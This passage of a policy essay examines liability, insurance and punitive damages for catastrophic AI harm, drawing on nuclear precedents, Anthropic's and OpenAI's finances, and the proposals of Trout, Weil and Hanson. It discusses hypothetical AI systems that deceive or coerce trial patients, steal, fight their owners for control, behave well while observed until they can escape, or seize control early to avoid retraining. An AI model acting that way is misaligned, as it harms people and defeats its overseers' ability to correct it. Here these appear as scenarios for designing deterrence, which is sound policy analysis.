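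Victims may still find it difficult to prove the cause, since a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. An operator could therefore escape some of the cost of an accident even under strict liability. American victims have never benefited from the waiver. The NRC decided that the accident at Three Mile Island, the country's worst commercial nuclear accident, did not qualify.

### What Three Mile Island cost

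On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and some families returned what they had not spent. They also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families. They later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003. The pool paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and the rest was expenses.

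Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. An operator will probably lose its reactor in a meltdown, so it has a strong reason to prevent one even if no neighbour ever sues. After the accident, the NRC worried that operators might be unable to pay for such a clean-up and began to require insurance for it. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

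No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of liability insurance, so the retrospective premiums, which make up more than nine-tenths of the promised money, remain untested.

### Do nuclear insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that had 23 member companies in 2019, writes all the liability policies for American reactors. Its engineers inspect plants, review incidents and recommend changes. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, the inspections protect members by reducing risk and supplying information for setting premiums. They supplement inspections by the NRC and the industry's own safety body.

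Premiums give operators only a weak incentive to reduce risk. The pool bases them on a reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating record. A good record earns a discount, but size and location usually matter most, and an operator can hardly change either once the plant is running. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, a tiny part of the cost of running it. The pool puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve and refunds part of it ten years later, but the refund depends on claims against the whole industry, not just the plant's own record. By 2018 the pool had returned about 62% of the reserve premiums paid between 1957 and 2008.

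Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the firms it insures, covers the plants themselves and has more at stake in each one. It employs its own loss-prevention engineers. If it needs money, it can demand ten times a member's annual premium, though it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. Members must keep an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral so that they can pay.

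*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators founded INPO in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice. Drawing on a study by Joseph Rees, Trout describes a utility that had ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of passing the warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

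But INPO could make that threat partly because the NRC can shut a plant down. The NRC also licenses every reactor, writes the safety rules and does its own inspections. It added requirements after the September 11 attacks and the Fukushima disaster, and would have had reason to do so no matter who insured the plants.

This makes the insurers' own contribution very hard to measure. Boomhower could compare Texas drillers with and without bonds, but every American power reactor has had a regulator and compulsory insurance from the start, and INPO soon covered the whole industry. Claims data don't help much either, because most of the claims concerned workers' exposure or routine releases. The insurers paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, and only Three Mile Island involved a significant accident. The record shows that insurers can inspect a dangerous industry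 for decades and stay in business, but not that reactors would have been safe with insurers and no regulator. Trout describes insurance as a complement to regulation, although he thinks that for AI it might work better than what public institutions can currently manage.

### What the cap is worth

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the harm above it. Estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

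A rough calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. For the draft that Hanson approved, the NRC collected operators' studies of the most severe accidents at their plants, which estimated off-site economic costs of $6 billion to $57 billion. The draft gives a 5% chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together, which is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. If every such accident did $57 billion of damage, about $40 billion would exceed the cap, and the expected shortfall would be roughly $2 million per reactor per year. If only one in ten released enough radiation to do that much damage, the expected shortfall would be about $200,000. If every one cost as much as Fukushima, it would be nearly $10 million.

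The cap matters less for a judgment-proof operator, which could not have paid anyway. It therefore mainly benefits large owners and suppliers, which the law excuses from costs they could have met.

### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but required them to have only about $1.1 billion (¥120 billion) of cover per site. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The draft that Hanson approved puts the total above $200 billion, which seems to include cleaning up the plant. The required cover was about 1% of either sum. Private nuclear policies in Japan excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so even that money came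 from the state, under a separate agreement with the operator.

TEPCO was one of the world's largest private utilities, but it could not pay the compensation. Bankruptcy would have left victims competing with its other creditors, and might have disrupted the clean-up and Tokyo's electricity supply. In 2011 the government set up a public body that advances TEPCO the money for compensation, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators repay over many years. In 2012 the state put ¥1 trillion of capital into the company and took a majority of the votes. Existing shareholders kept a stake but lost most of their money.

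Japan had to design its industry pool after the accident. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it could pay only what its assets allowed, and the rescue moved much of the remaining cost to taxpayers, electricity customers and other utilities. A firm that expects such a rescue has less reason to avoid needing one, which Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard".

The American scheme would have made more money available. The Congressional Research Service puts the industry's limit for an accident at three reactors on one site at $47.8 billion, because owners would owe premiums for each of the three. That is about half of the $90 billion and less than a quarter of the $200 billion. One disaster is not enough to tell whether a larger insurance requirement would have led TEPCO to build a higher sea wall, but an insurer with tens of billions of dollars at stake would have had good reason to ask about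 the existing one.

### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout wants developers of frontier AI models to bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). The definition includes near misses, so a developer could be strictly liable for modest harm from an accident that could easily have been catastrophic. Like a reactor operator, the developer would give up most defences based on its own care or the victim's conduct, but it could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

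Developers would also have to insure this liability. Trout's first reason is that they are partly judgment-proof. He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they will move faster. Under compulsory insurance, such a firm would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk before it released anything. Because no single insurer could carry the risk, insurers would have to form a pool. This would remove the usual objection to funding safety research, which is that competitors can use the results. Trout's later proposal for an AI insurance mandate is narrower and favours a specialised mutual insurer.

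Trout points out that a cap can increase what a firm has at stake, even though it sounds like a concession to the industry, if the cap is well above the firm's assets and insurance covers the difference. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to reduce how much they do.

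The invented example shows how much depends on that figure. Suppose the law capped liability at $200 billion and an insurer charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $2 billion without the precaution and $1 billion with it. The precaution would then be worth $1 billion to the developer, up from $0.65 billion without insurance, but it costs $2 billion, so the developer would still decline it. The cap would have to reach $400 billion to change that decision. The developer would also still release a system that earned it $3 billion, because its premium would be only $2 billion even though the system imposed $10 billion of expected harm on others.

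### How far the comparison holds

In 1957 companies refused to build reactors without a liability cap, so Congress got a new industry in return for granting one. AI developers have built their systems without a cap, so a legislature that capped their liability would need to get something else in return, presumably compulsory insurance.

An AI pool would also have far fewer firms to draw on. The American nuclear pool spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five developers shared the cost of the trillion-dollar accident, each would owe $200 billion, more than the developer in the example could lose in total. Developers may also lose their income just when the payments fall due, if governments respond to an AI disaster by halting similar systems. Nuclear pools have the same weakness. Japan's utilities had shut down all their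 reactors within about 14 months of the Fukushima accident.

The lack of past losses need not prevent insurers from covering AI harm. Nuclear insurers offered cover in 1957 with no record of accidents, and they say they still rely on judgement because they have too few losses for statistics. But they have never offered very much. The original $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 money, more than the $450 million the pool offered in 2019. A $200 billion cap would be 400 times what the pool offers per site today. Most of the money in the American scheme comes from the operators' own promises to contribute, so it matters a great deal that there are so few AI developers.

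Trout expects insurers to make up for missing data by modelling how accidents could happen. Nuclear engineers do this by estimating how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and tracing the effects of those failures through a plant design that may stay in use for decades. No comparably established method exists for AI catastrophes, and developers often replace their models within months. An AI insurer could still test systems and inspect a developer's security, but it would have to base its premiums on much less reliable estimates.

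A reactor also stays in one place, inside a containment building, with a known quantity of fuel, so insurers can count the people who live nearby and value their property. A developer can run copies of an AI model in many places at once, and anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run more. This complicates channelling, because under Price-Anderson claims go to the company that runs the reactor and can switch it off, whereas under Trout's proposal they would go to the company that made the model. The developer is also the operator when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when someone else runs it from published or stolen weights.

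Nuclear operators have a reason to prevent accidents that AI developers may lack. A meltdown destroys a valuable reactor and leaves its owner with an enormous clean-up, whatever the courts decide. An AI system that helped someone release a virus would still work afterwards, and its developer could keep selling it unless customers or the government objected. Liability and regulation would therefore have to provide more of the incentive for safety than they do at a nuclear plant.

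The scheme's $16.3 billion would cover more than a quarter of the cost of the worst accident in the operators' studies, but less than 2% of the cost of the trillion-dollar accident. Trout limits the proposal to catastrophes that remain insurable, and envisages government reinsurance or indemnities for larger ones. Like Price-Anderson's promise of help from Congress, this government support assumes that a government would still exist to pay.

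## How much Anthropic and OpenAI could pay, and what insurers will cover

Trout's case for compulsory insurance starts from the claim that AI developers could not pay for a catastrophe themselves. Outsiders could check this only roughly while the leading developers were private companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) let outsiders check the claim much better for that company.

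### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which draws on an amended version of the filing. The developer in the invented example can lose almost exactly that amount. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but most of that was a non-cash charge on notes that convert into shares.

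Anthropic sold the shares to investors at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The company received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). With September's balance, the total is about $249 billion, not counting bankers' fees or whatever the company has earned or spent since.

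Anthropic's market value is several times larger and much less stable. Its shares fell to $73.85 on November 25 and reached a record $122.18 on December 3, which valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. With the same number of shares, the November low implies a value of about $985 billion. Some reports of the first day's trading, such as The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), gave a higher figure, apparently because they counted stock options and other shares not yet issued.

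Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on buying and leasing computing capacity, far more than it has. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year of September 30 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists the largest sums as $161 billion for equipment leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, and the newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it must pay some of its biggest suppliers whether or not it uses the computers. Investors supplied Anthropic's cash to pay for computing, so much of it may be gone by the time anyone sues.

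### What outsiders know about OpenAI

OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish its accounts, so its figures come from journalists and investors. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and had an operating loss of around $13.5 billion in its latest quarter.

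OpenAI's cash can only be estimated. The company raised $122 billion earlier in 2026. ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on The Information and Reuters, says that OpenAI will burn about $45 billion over the year and had raised about $11 billion of a new round by early November. If investors have handed over everything they promised, that leaves roughly $88 billion, plus whatever OpenAI had in January. This estimate could easily be wrong by tens of billions. Even the annualized revenue figure that OpenAI gives investors fell by almost $20 billion in a month, to $50 billion in September, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

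### Cash or company value?

Cash is the better guide to what victims might collect, because it keeps its value even if nobody wants the company's products after an accident. But the owners could lose more than the cash. If a judgment exceeded it, creditors could take the whole business, including its expected future profits. In Shavell's model, the assets that determine how much care a firm takes should therefore be close to the value of the whole company.

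Changing the measure reverses the result of the invented example, in which a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| What the developer could lose | Amount | Expected loss avoided by the precaution | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cash (rough estimate) | $88 billion | $0.44 billion | No |
| Anthropic's cash, September 30 | $132 billion | $0.66 billion | No |
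| Anthropic's cash after listing | $249 billion | $1.25 billion | No |
| Anthropic's market value, November 25 | $985 billion | $4.9 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's target valuation | $1.25 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic's market value, December 3 | $1.63 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

The avoided loss cannot exceed $5 billion because the court would award no more than the $1 trillion of harm. If company value is the right measure, these two developers have about enough at stake to treat a trillion-dollar accident as seriously as society would want, and the judgment-proof problem arises only for larger accidents. A disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic, which Friedman put at $16 trillion, would cost Anthropic's owners about 10 cents per dollar of harm. Halving a 1% chance of such a disaster would be worth $80 billion to the public but only about $8 billion to the owners.

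The same disaster could also destroy much of the company's value, because customers might leave or governments might ban similar systems. The owners would have the same reason to prevent the accident, since they lose the money whether through a court judgment or a fall in the company's value, but the victims could collect much less. Anthropic's assets other than cash were worth about $1.38 trillion on December 3. If those assets lost nine-tenths of their value, the company would have about $390 billion left, including its cash, or 39 cents for each dollar of the trillion, before any other creditor took a share.

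A collapse weakens the owners' incentive if they expect it to happen regardless of what they do. If a rival's accident could shut down the whole industry, a careful developer has less future profit to protect. Valuations also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's rose by about two-thirds in the eight days to December 3, while the harm its systems could do presumably barely changed.

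A high valuation can even discourage precautions that take time. Suppose a safety delay made a developer worth $1.63 trillion lose some customers and 1% of its market value. Its owners would lose $16 billion, more than three times the $5 billion they would save in expected damages. Much of that would go to the rival that won the customers and so would not be a loss to society, but the owners would still count it against the delay. And PG&E's managers neglected a cheap repair even though their shareholders stood to lose roughly as much as the fires would cost. For these reasons, the "yes" in the bottom half of the table shows only that the developer could afford to be careful and would gain by it.

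### How many deaths the cash would cover

The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and they derive it from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of dying. At that value, Anthropic's $249 billion is equivalent to about 18,000 deaths, and the $132 billion it had in September to about 9,600. The trillion-dollar accident is equivalent to about 73,000 deaths, compared with the more than a million Americans killed by the coronavirus.

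Courts instead award damages that mainly replace the money and support the family has lost. These are usually much smaller than this figure, so the same cash would compensate more families. But smaller awards also weaken deterrence. Even a developer that can pay every judgment in full pays less than the harm as the government measures it, so it has too little reason to take care.

### Where injured people rank among creditors

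American bankruptcy law gives secured lenders the first claim on the company's collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid next, followed by certain wages and taxes. People with injury claims then share what is left with suppliers and unsecured bondholders, in proportion to what the company owes each of them. Shareholders are paid last. Texas has priority over lenders for the cost of plugging oil wells, but people injured by an AI system have no comparable priority.

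Anthropic's computing contracts could greatly increase the claims against it in bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can abandon a contract, but the supplier then has a claim for its losses that ranks equally with the victims' claims. If the suppliers could prove losses of $450 billion, about half of the commitments, then after the trillion-dollar accident $249 billion of cash would have to cover $1.45 trillion of claims. Victims would recover 17 cents on the dollar instead of 25. The suppliers would first have to look for other customers, and any they found would reduce their claims, but few companies might want the computers after an AI disaster.

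Borrowing would leave victims even worse off. The Korea Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC the company hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow in future. Its bonds are now rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. If lenders took equipment or the rights to the models as collateral, victims could claim only on what remained. Debt also reduces the owners' share of the company's value, and so the amount they can lose.

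### Why insurers offer so little

Anthropic told prospective investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to the National Law Review. These warnings are consistent with what insurers have been willing to sell, though companies going public routinely list many risks, partly because shareholders can sue over omitted ones.

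In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That is less than the $500 million that the American nuclear pool provides for each reactor site, and 0.03% of the cost of the trillion-dollar accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the report, says that OpenAI was considering "self-insurance", or setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Unlike insurance, self-insurance adds nothing to what victims can collect, because the money already belongs to the company. It helps them only if the company puts the money where other creditors can't reach it.

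Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), has offered AI cover with a limit of $50 million. Covering $1 trillion would take 20,000 policies of that size.

Insurers can promise large sums when losses are independent. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. Their insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, annual claims will nearly always total between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer needs only about $30 million in reserve beyond the expected claims.

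Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and that its one serious flaw would affect them all at once. The insurer's expected claims are still $100 million a year, but it now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. To be able to pay, it must have access to the whole $10 billion. If the investors who supply that capital want an extra 8% a year for putting it at risk, that adds $800 million a year, eight times the expected claims. Only a very worried business would pay a premium high enough to cover this.

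Insurers spread the risk of hurricanes by also covering earthquakes in Japan and fires in Australia, which are unlikely to happen in the same week. They have much less scope to spread the risk of an AI model used around the world, since one flaw could cause losses in every country and type of business on the same day. Compulsory insurance and a mutual insurer are both meant to raise more of the capital to cover such losses from developers.

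### Cover for businesses that use AI

A hospital that uses an AI system needs different insurance from the company that trained it. The hospital's insurer covers mistakes that affect that hospital's patients, while the developer's insurer covers harm from every hospital, bank and factory that uses the model, and from anyone who misuses it. A single developer policy can therefore be exposed to all the simultaneous losses in the example above.

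Insurers have also started to withdraw cover from users of AI. Many older liability policies don't mention AI and may cover harm that it causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and some other harms arising from the technology. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the count does not show how many customers have lost cover.

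Other policies fill only part of the gap. Cyber insurance can pay for a data breach or a fraud carried out with a faked voice, but it usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to an insurance broker in Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. Bloomberg Law reports that some new AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, the black-box exclusion could rule out most claims over a frontier model, since Anthropic says that developers can't fully control any given output.

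The industry disagrees about what should come next. The National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first excluded from general policies and later covered through a separate market. Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh told CNBC that familiar kinds of harm can happen through AI, and that separating AI incidents from other risks could make policies much harder to manage. Her argument is stronger for a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price than for a flaw that harms thousands of policyholders at once, because the insurer then has to handle many simultaneous claims, whatever kind of harm each involves.

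Customers' insurance may do little to protect a developer. An insurer that pays a customer's claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, as the insurers that collected $11 billion from PG&E did. If the customer is uninsured and has little money, the injured person has more reason to sue the developer directly. A developer can limit its liability in its contracts with customers, but a bystander who never signed one can still claim the full amount.

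### Parents, investors and lenders

Amazon and Google each own Anthropic shares that were worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and either could pay far more than that for an accident. But unless a court pierced the corporate veil, limited liability would restrict their losses to their shares and perhaps some of the money Anthropic has agreed to pay them for computing. Google and Amazon also receive non-voting shares, according to thezvi, which would make it harder for a claimant to argue that either runs the company.

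A 1998 Supreme Court decision about a chemical plant in Michigan, *United States v. Bestfoods*, gave economists a way to measure how much this protection matters. The Court held that a parent company is not liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The government must either pierce the veil or show that the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Some regional appeals courts had already taken roughly this view, while others had made it easier to hold the parent liable, so the ruling gave parents new protection in only part of the country.

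*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% when their parents gained protection from liability, compared with subsidiaries whose parents already had it. The subsidiaries appear to have spent less on equipment that reduces pollution, since the evidence does not suggest that they produced more. The effect varied with how close a subsidiary was to insolvency, as the judgment-proof model would predict.

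This is good evidence that a parent's exposure affects how carefully its subsidiary behaves, because the Court changed the rule for some firms and left others as a comparison. How far it applies to AI is less certain. Factories release pollution every year, so managers and regulators can see the results of spending less on safety, but an AI catastrophe may never have happened before. A parent can also order its subsidiary to buy better equipment, whereas Amazon could only press Anthropic to take a precaution, and Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, could refuse.

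Lenders can set conditions before they lend, much as a surety can before it backs an oil driller, but they care mainly about repayment. A lender with good collateral might get all its money back from a developer whose victims recovered only a small fraction of their losses, so it has little reason to pay for safety inspections. Taxpayers may also pay if a government decides that a developer is too important to fail, as Japan's government did with TEPCO.

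### Google, Meta and the smallest developers

Google and Meta develop frontier models, but they also have advertising businesses that earn tens of billions of dollars a year in profit. Most of that income could continue if an AI disaster forced them to withdraw their models, so victims would have more to claim from than at Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell little besides AI. SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the Grok models, also has a large rocket and satellite business. But any of these companies could move its riskiest AI work into a subsidiary with few assets, and Akey and Appel's result suggests that the subsidiary would spend less on safety.

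Small developers, at the other extreme, are much more like the small Texas drillers than like PG&E. A start-up with $100 million to lose would value the precaution in the invented example at $500,000, a four-thousandth of its price. Such a firm usually can't afford to train a model as capable as the largest developers', which limits the damage it could do. But it can download and modify an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) for far less than it would cost to train one. If the start-up then publishes its own version, it cannot recall the copies, and someone with no assets may be running the copy that causes harm.

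Anthropic's accounts support Trout's view that frontier developers are partly judgment-proof, able to pay for ordinary harm but not for the worst catastrophes. But Anthropic could pay more than his proposal assumed. It now has more cash than the $200 billion he suggested as a rough upper bound for a useful liability cap. If Anthropic's owners could lose the whole company, the $2 billion precaution would save them $5 billion in expected damages. Under the cap, which is meant to make developers more careful, it would save them only $1 billion, so on damages alone they would have a reason to skip it.

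## Punitive damages for catastrophes that no court could compensate

Increasing the damages for a catastrophe does not help if the developer has already lost everything or nobody is left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can still compensate. The court would compensate the victims and then add punitive damages for the larger, uninsurable harm that the same conduct risked.

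His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they become ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, but could not have been sure the failure would stop at a few hundred injured patients. The trial is a warning incident, a harm small enough for a court to compensate that shows the same failure could cause a catastrophe.

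If releasing the system had carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the value of what extinction would destroy, divided among the lawsuits over related harms. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.7 million. At that rate, the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive would be valued at about $110 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is about $110 billion.

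A court would also have to decide which harms count as uninsurable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says insurance policies currently go up to about $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more cover.

### Weil's formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff would receive:

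S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct (the cost of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability, then added up) |
| Cₚ | This plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| Cₜ | The total compensable harm expected from the conduct |
| Eₚ | How far preventing this plaintiff's injury also reduces the uninsurable risk |
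| Eₐ | The average of that figure across all the compensable harms |

The jury would estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. The award therefore wouldn't be reduced on the ground that the catastrophe never happened. The first fraction sets each plaintiff's share of N in proportion to their injury.

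The second fraction adjusts that share. Eₚ is an elasticity, the ratio of two percentage changes. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2.

Suppose the system in the drug trial injures some patients by deceiving them and others by confusing two drugs with similar names. Making the system more honest would probably also reduce the danger that it deceives its developer about something far worse, while a better list of drug names would not. If the elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for confusion, and the two groups suffer equal harm, the deceived patients receive five-sixths of the punitive damages. This gives the developer the strongest incentive to prevent the injuries that have the same cause as a catastrophe.

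### Hanson's earlier version

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a similar rule in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it escapes their control and kills everyone. Hanson reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, such as a system that tried to hide its plans and failed. If developers had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also work harder to avoid the disaster.

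His formula for the total damages, with k for the number of aggravating conditions, is:

D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would set M above zero and F above one. k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, stole property, or was negligently monitored by its owner. If F were 3 and M close to zero, a $1 billion harm that met four conditions would cost the developer $81 billion. A fifth condition would raise that to $243 billion.

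Hanson's formula deliberately contains no estimate of how likely or how bad a catastrophe was, because he wanted a policy that would not depend on anyone's opinion of the risk. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it weights all eight conditions equally, and that many of them are matters of degree, so juries would still need a lot of discretion. Weil's own formula is based directly on the expected harm, but it needs numbers that are much harder to find. He told AXRP that a simpler formula with easily estimated inputs would be very valuable, but he doesn't think anyone can write a good one yet.

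### The award in the invented example

The developer in the invented example can lose $130 billion, and its system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The developer could not pay for $870 billion of that harm, so N, the expected harm it could not pay for, is $8.7 billion. Suppose the system also has a 10% chance of a warning incident that does $1 billion of harm, and that this is the only compensable harm. The two elasticities are then equal and cancel out.

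The expected compensable harm, Cₜ, is $0.1 billion. The victims' damages, Cₚ, are $1 billion, or ten times Cₜ, so the punitive award is ten times N, or $87 billion. The developer can pay both the damages and the award. Before the release, a 10% chance of paying $87 billion has an expected cost of $8.7 billion, which equals N, the part of the risk that the developer could previously ignore.

If the warning incident has only a 5% chance, the award must be $174 billion to have the same expected cost, which is more than the developer can pay. The table shows what happens as warning incidents become rarer. It assumes that at most one of the two accidents happens and that the $2 billion precaution halves the chance of each.

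| Chance of a warning incident | Punitive award needed | Can the developer pay? | Expected payment for warning incidents | Value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $87 billion | Yes | $8.8 billion | $5.05 billion |
| 5% | $174 billion | No | $6.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2% | $435 billion | No | $2.6 billion | $1.95 billion |
| 1% | $870 billion | No | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

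In the top row, the precaution saves the developer as much as it saves society, so the developer buys it. The developer would also drop a system earning only $3 billion, because releasing it would now cost about $7 billion even with the precaution. Once the chance of a warning incident falls below about 6.7%, the developer cannot pay the full award, but it keeps buying the precaution until the chance is close to 2%. An award too big to pay can therefore still change the decision, because the developer risks losing everything in a warning incident as well as in the catastrophe.

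Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives a rule of thumb for these limits. If there are 1,000 warning incidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten warning incidents per catastrophe, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. Ten are enough in the top row because the catastrophe would cost less than ten times the developer's assets.

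Extinction would cost far more. A one-in-a-million chance of it would be an expected harm of $110 billion, and the developer could pay the damages for that only if a warning incident was at least 85% likely. For a chance of one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $1.1 trillion, and the developer could not pay the damages even if a warning incident was certain. The threat of damages could still deter a developer that was certain to lose everything by releasing the system. But if a warning incident had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to lose only $13 billion for imposing $1.1 trillion of expected harm.

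### Catastrophes that come without warning

Weil's proposal depends on warning incidents being likely, and some dangerous systems might not cause any. A system that recognised it was under observation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that punitive damages would not reduce this kind of risk.

He has several reasons for thinking that warnings will be common enough. A system might try to take control too early because it expects its developer to retrain it and change its goals. It might also pursue only its immediate task, regardless of whether it gets caught afterwards, like the system in the drug trial. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might. The scheme could also work without a single award if expecting to pay made developers careful enough.

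These replies are reasonable for clumsy or short-sighted systems but weaker for systems that are good at concealment. Such systems are more dangerous and less likely to cause a small accident first, so developers would pay the least for the most serious risks. Weil says that if warning incidents are unlikely, governments may need a backstop, such as requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

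### Preventing the incident but not the danger

A developer might respond to punitive damages by preventing warning incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could stop its system from running clinical trials but leave the system's tendency to deceive people unchanged.

Weil designed the formula to remove the reward for doing this. If the developer halves the chance of a warning incident but leaves N alone, Cₜ also halves and the award doubles, so the expected punitive damages stay the same. But this works only while the developer can pay the larger award. In the example it can't, so reducing the chance of a warning incident from 10% to 5% lowers its expected payment from $8.8 billion to $6.5 billion. Reducing the chance to 1% would save it $7.5 billion, more than the real precaution would.

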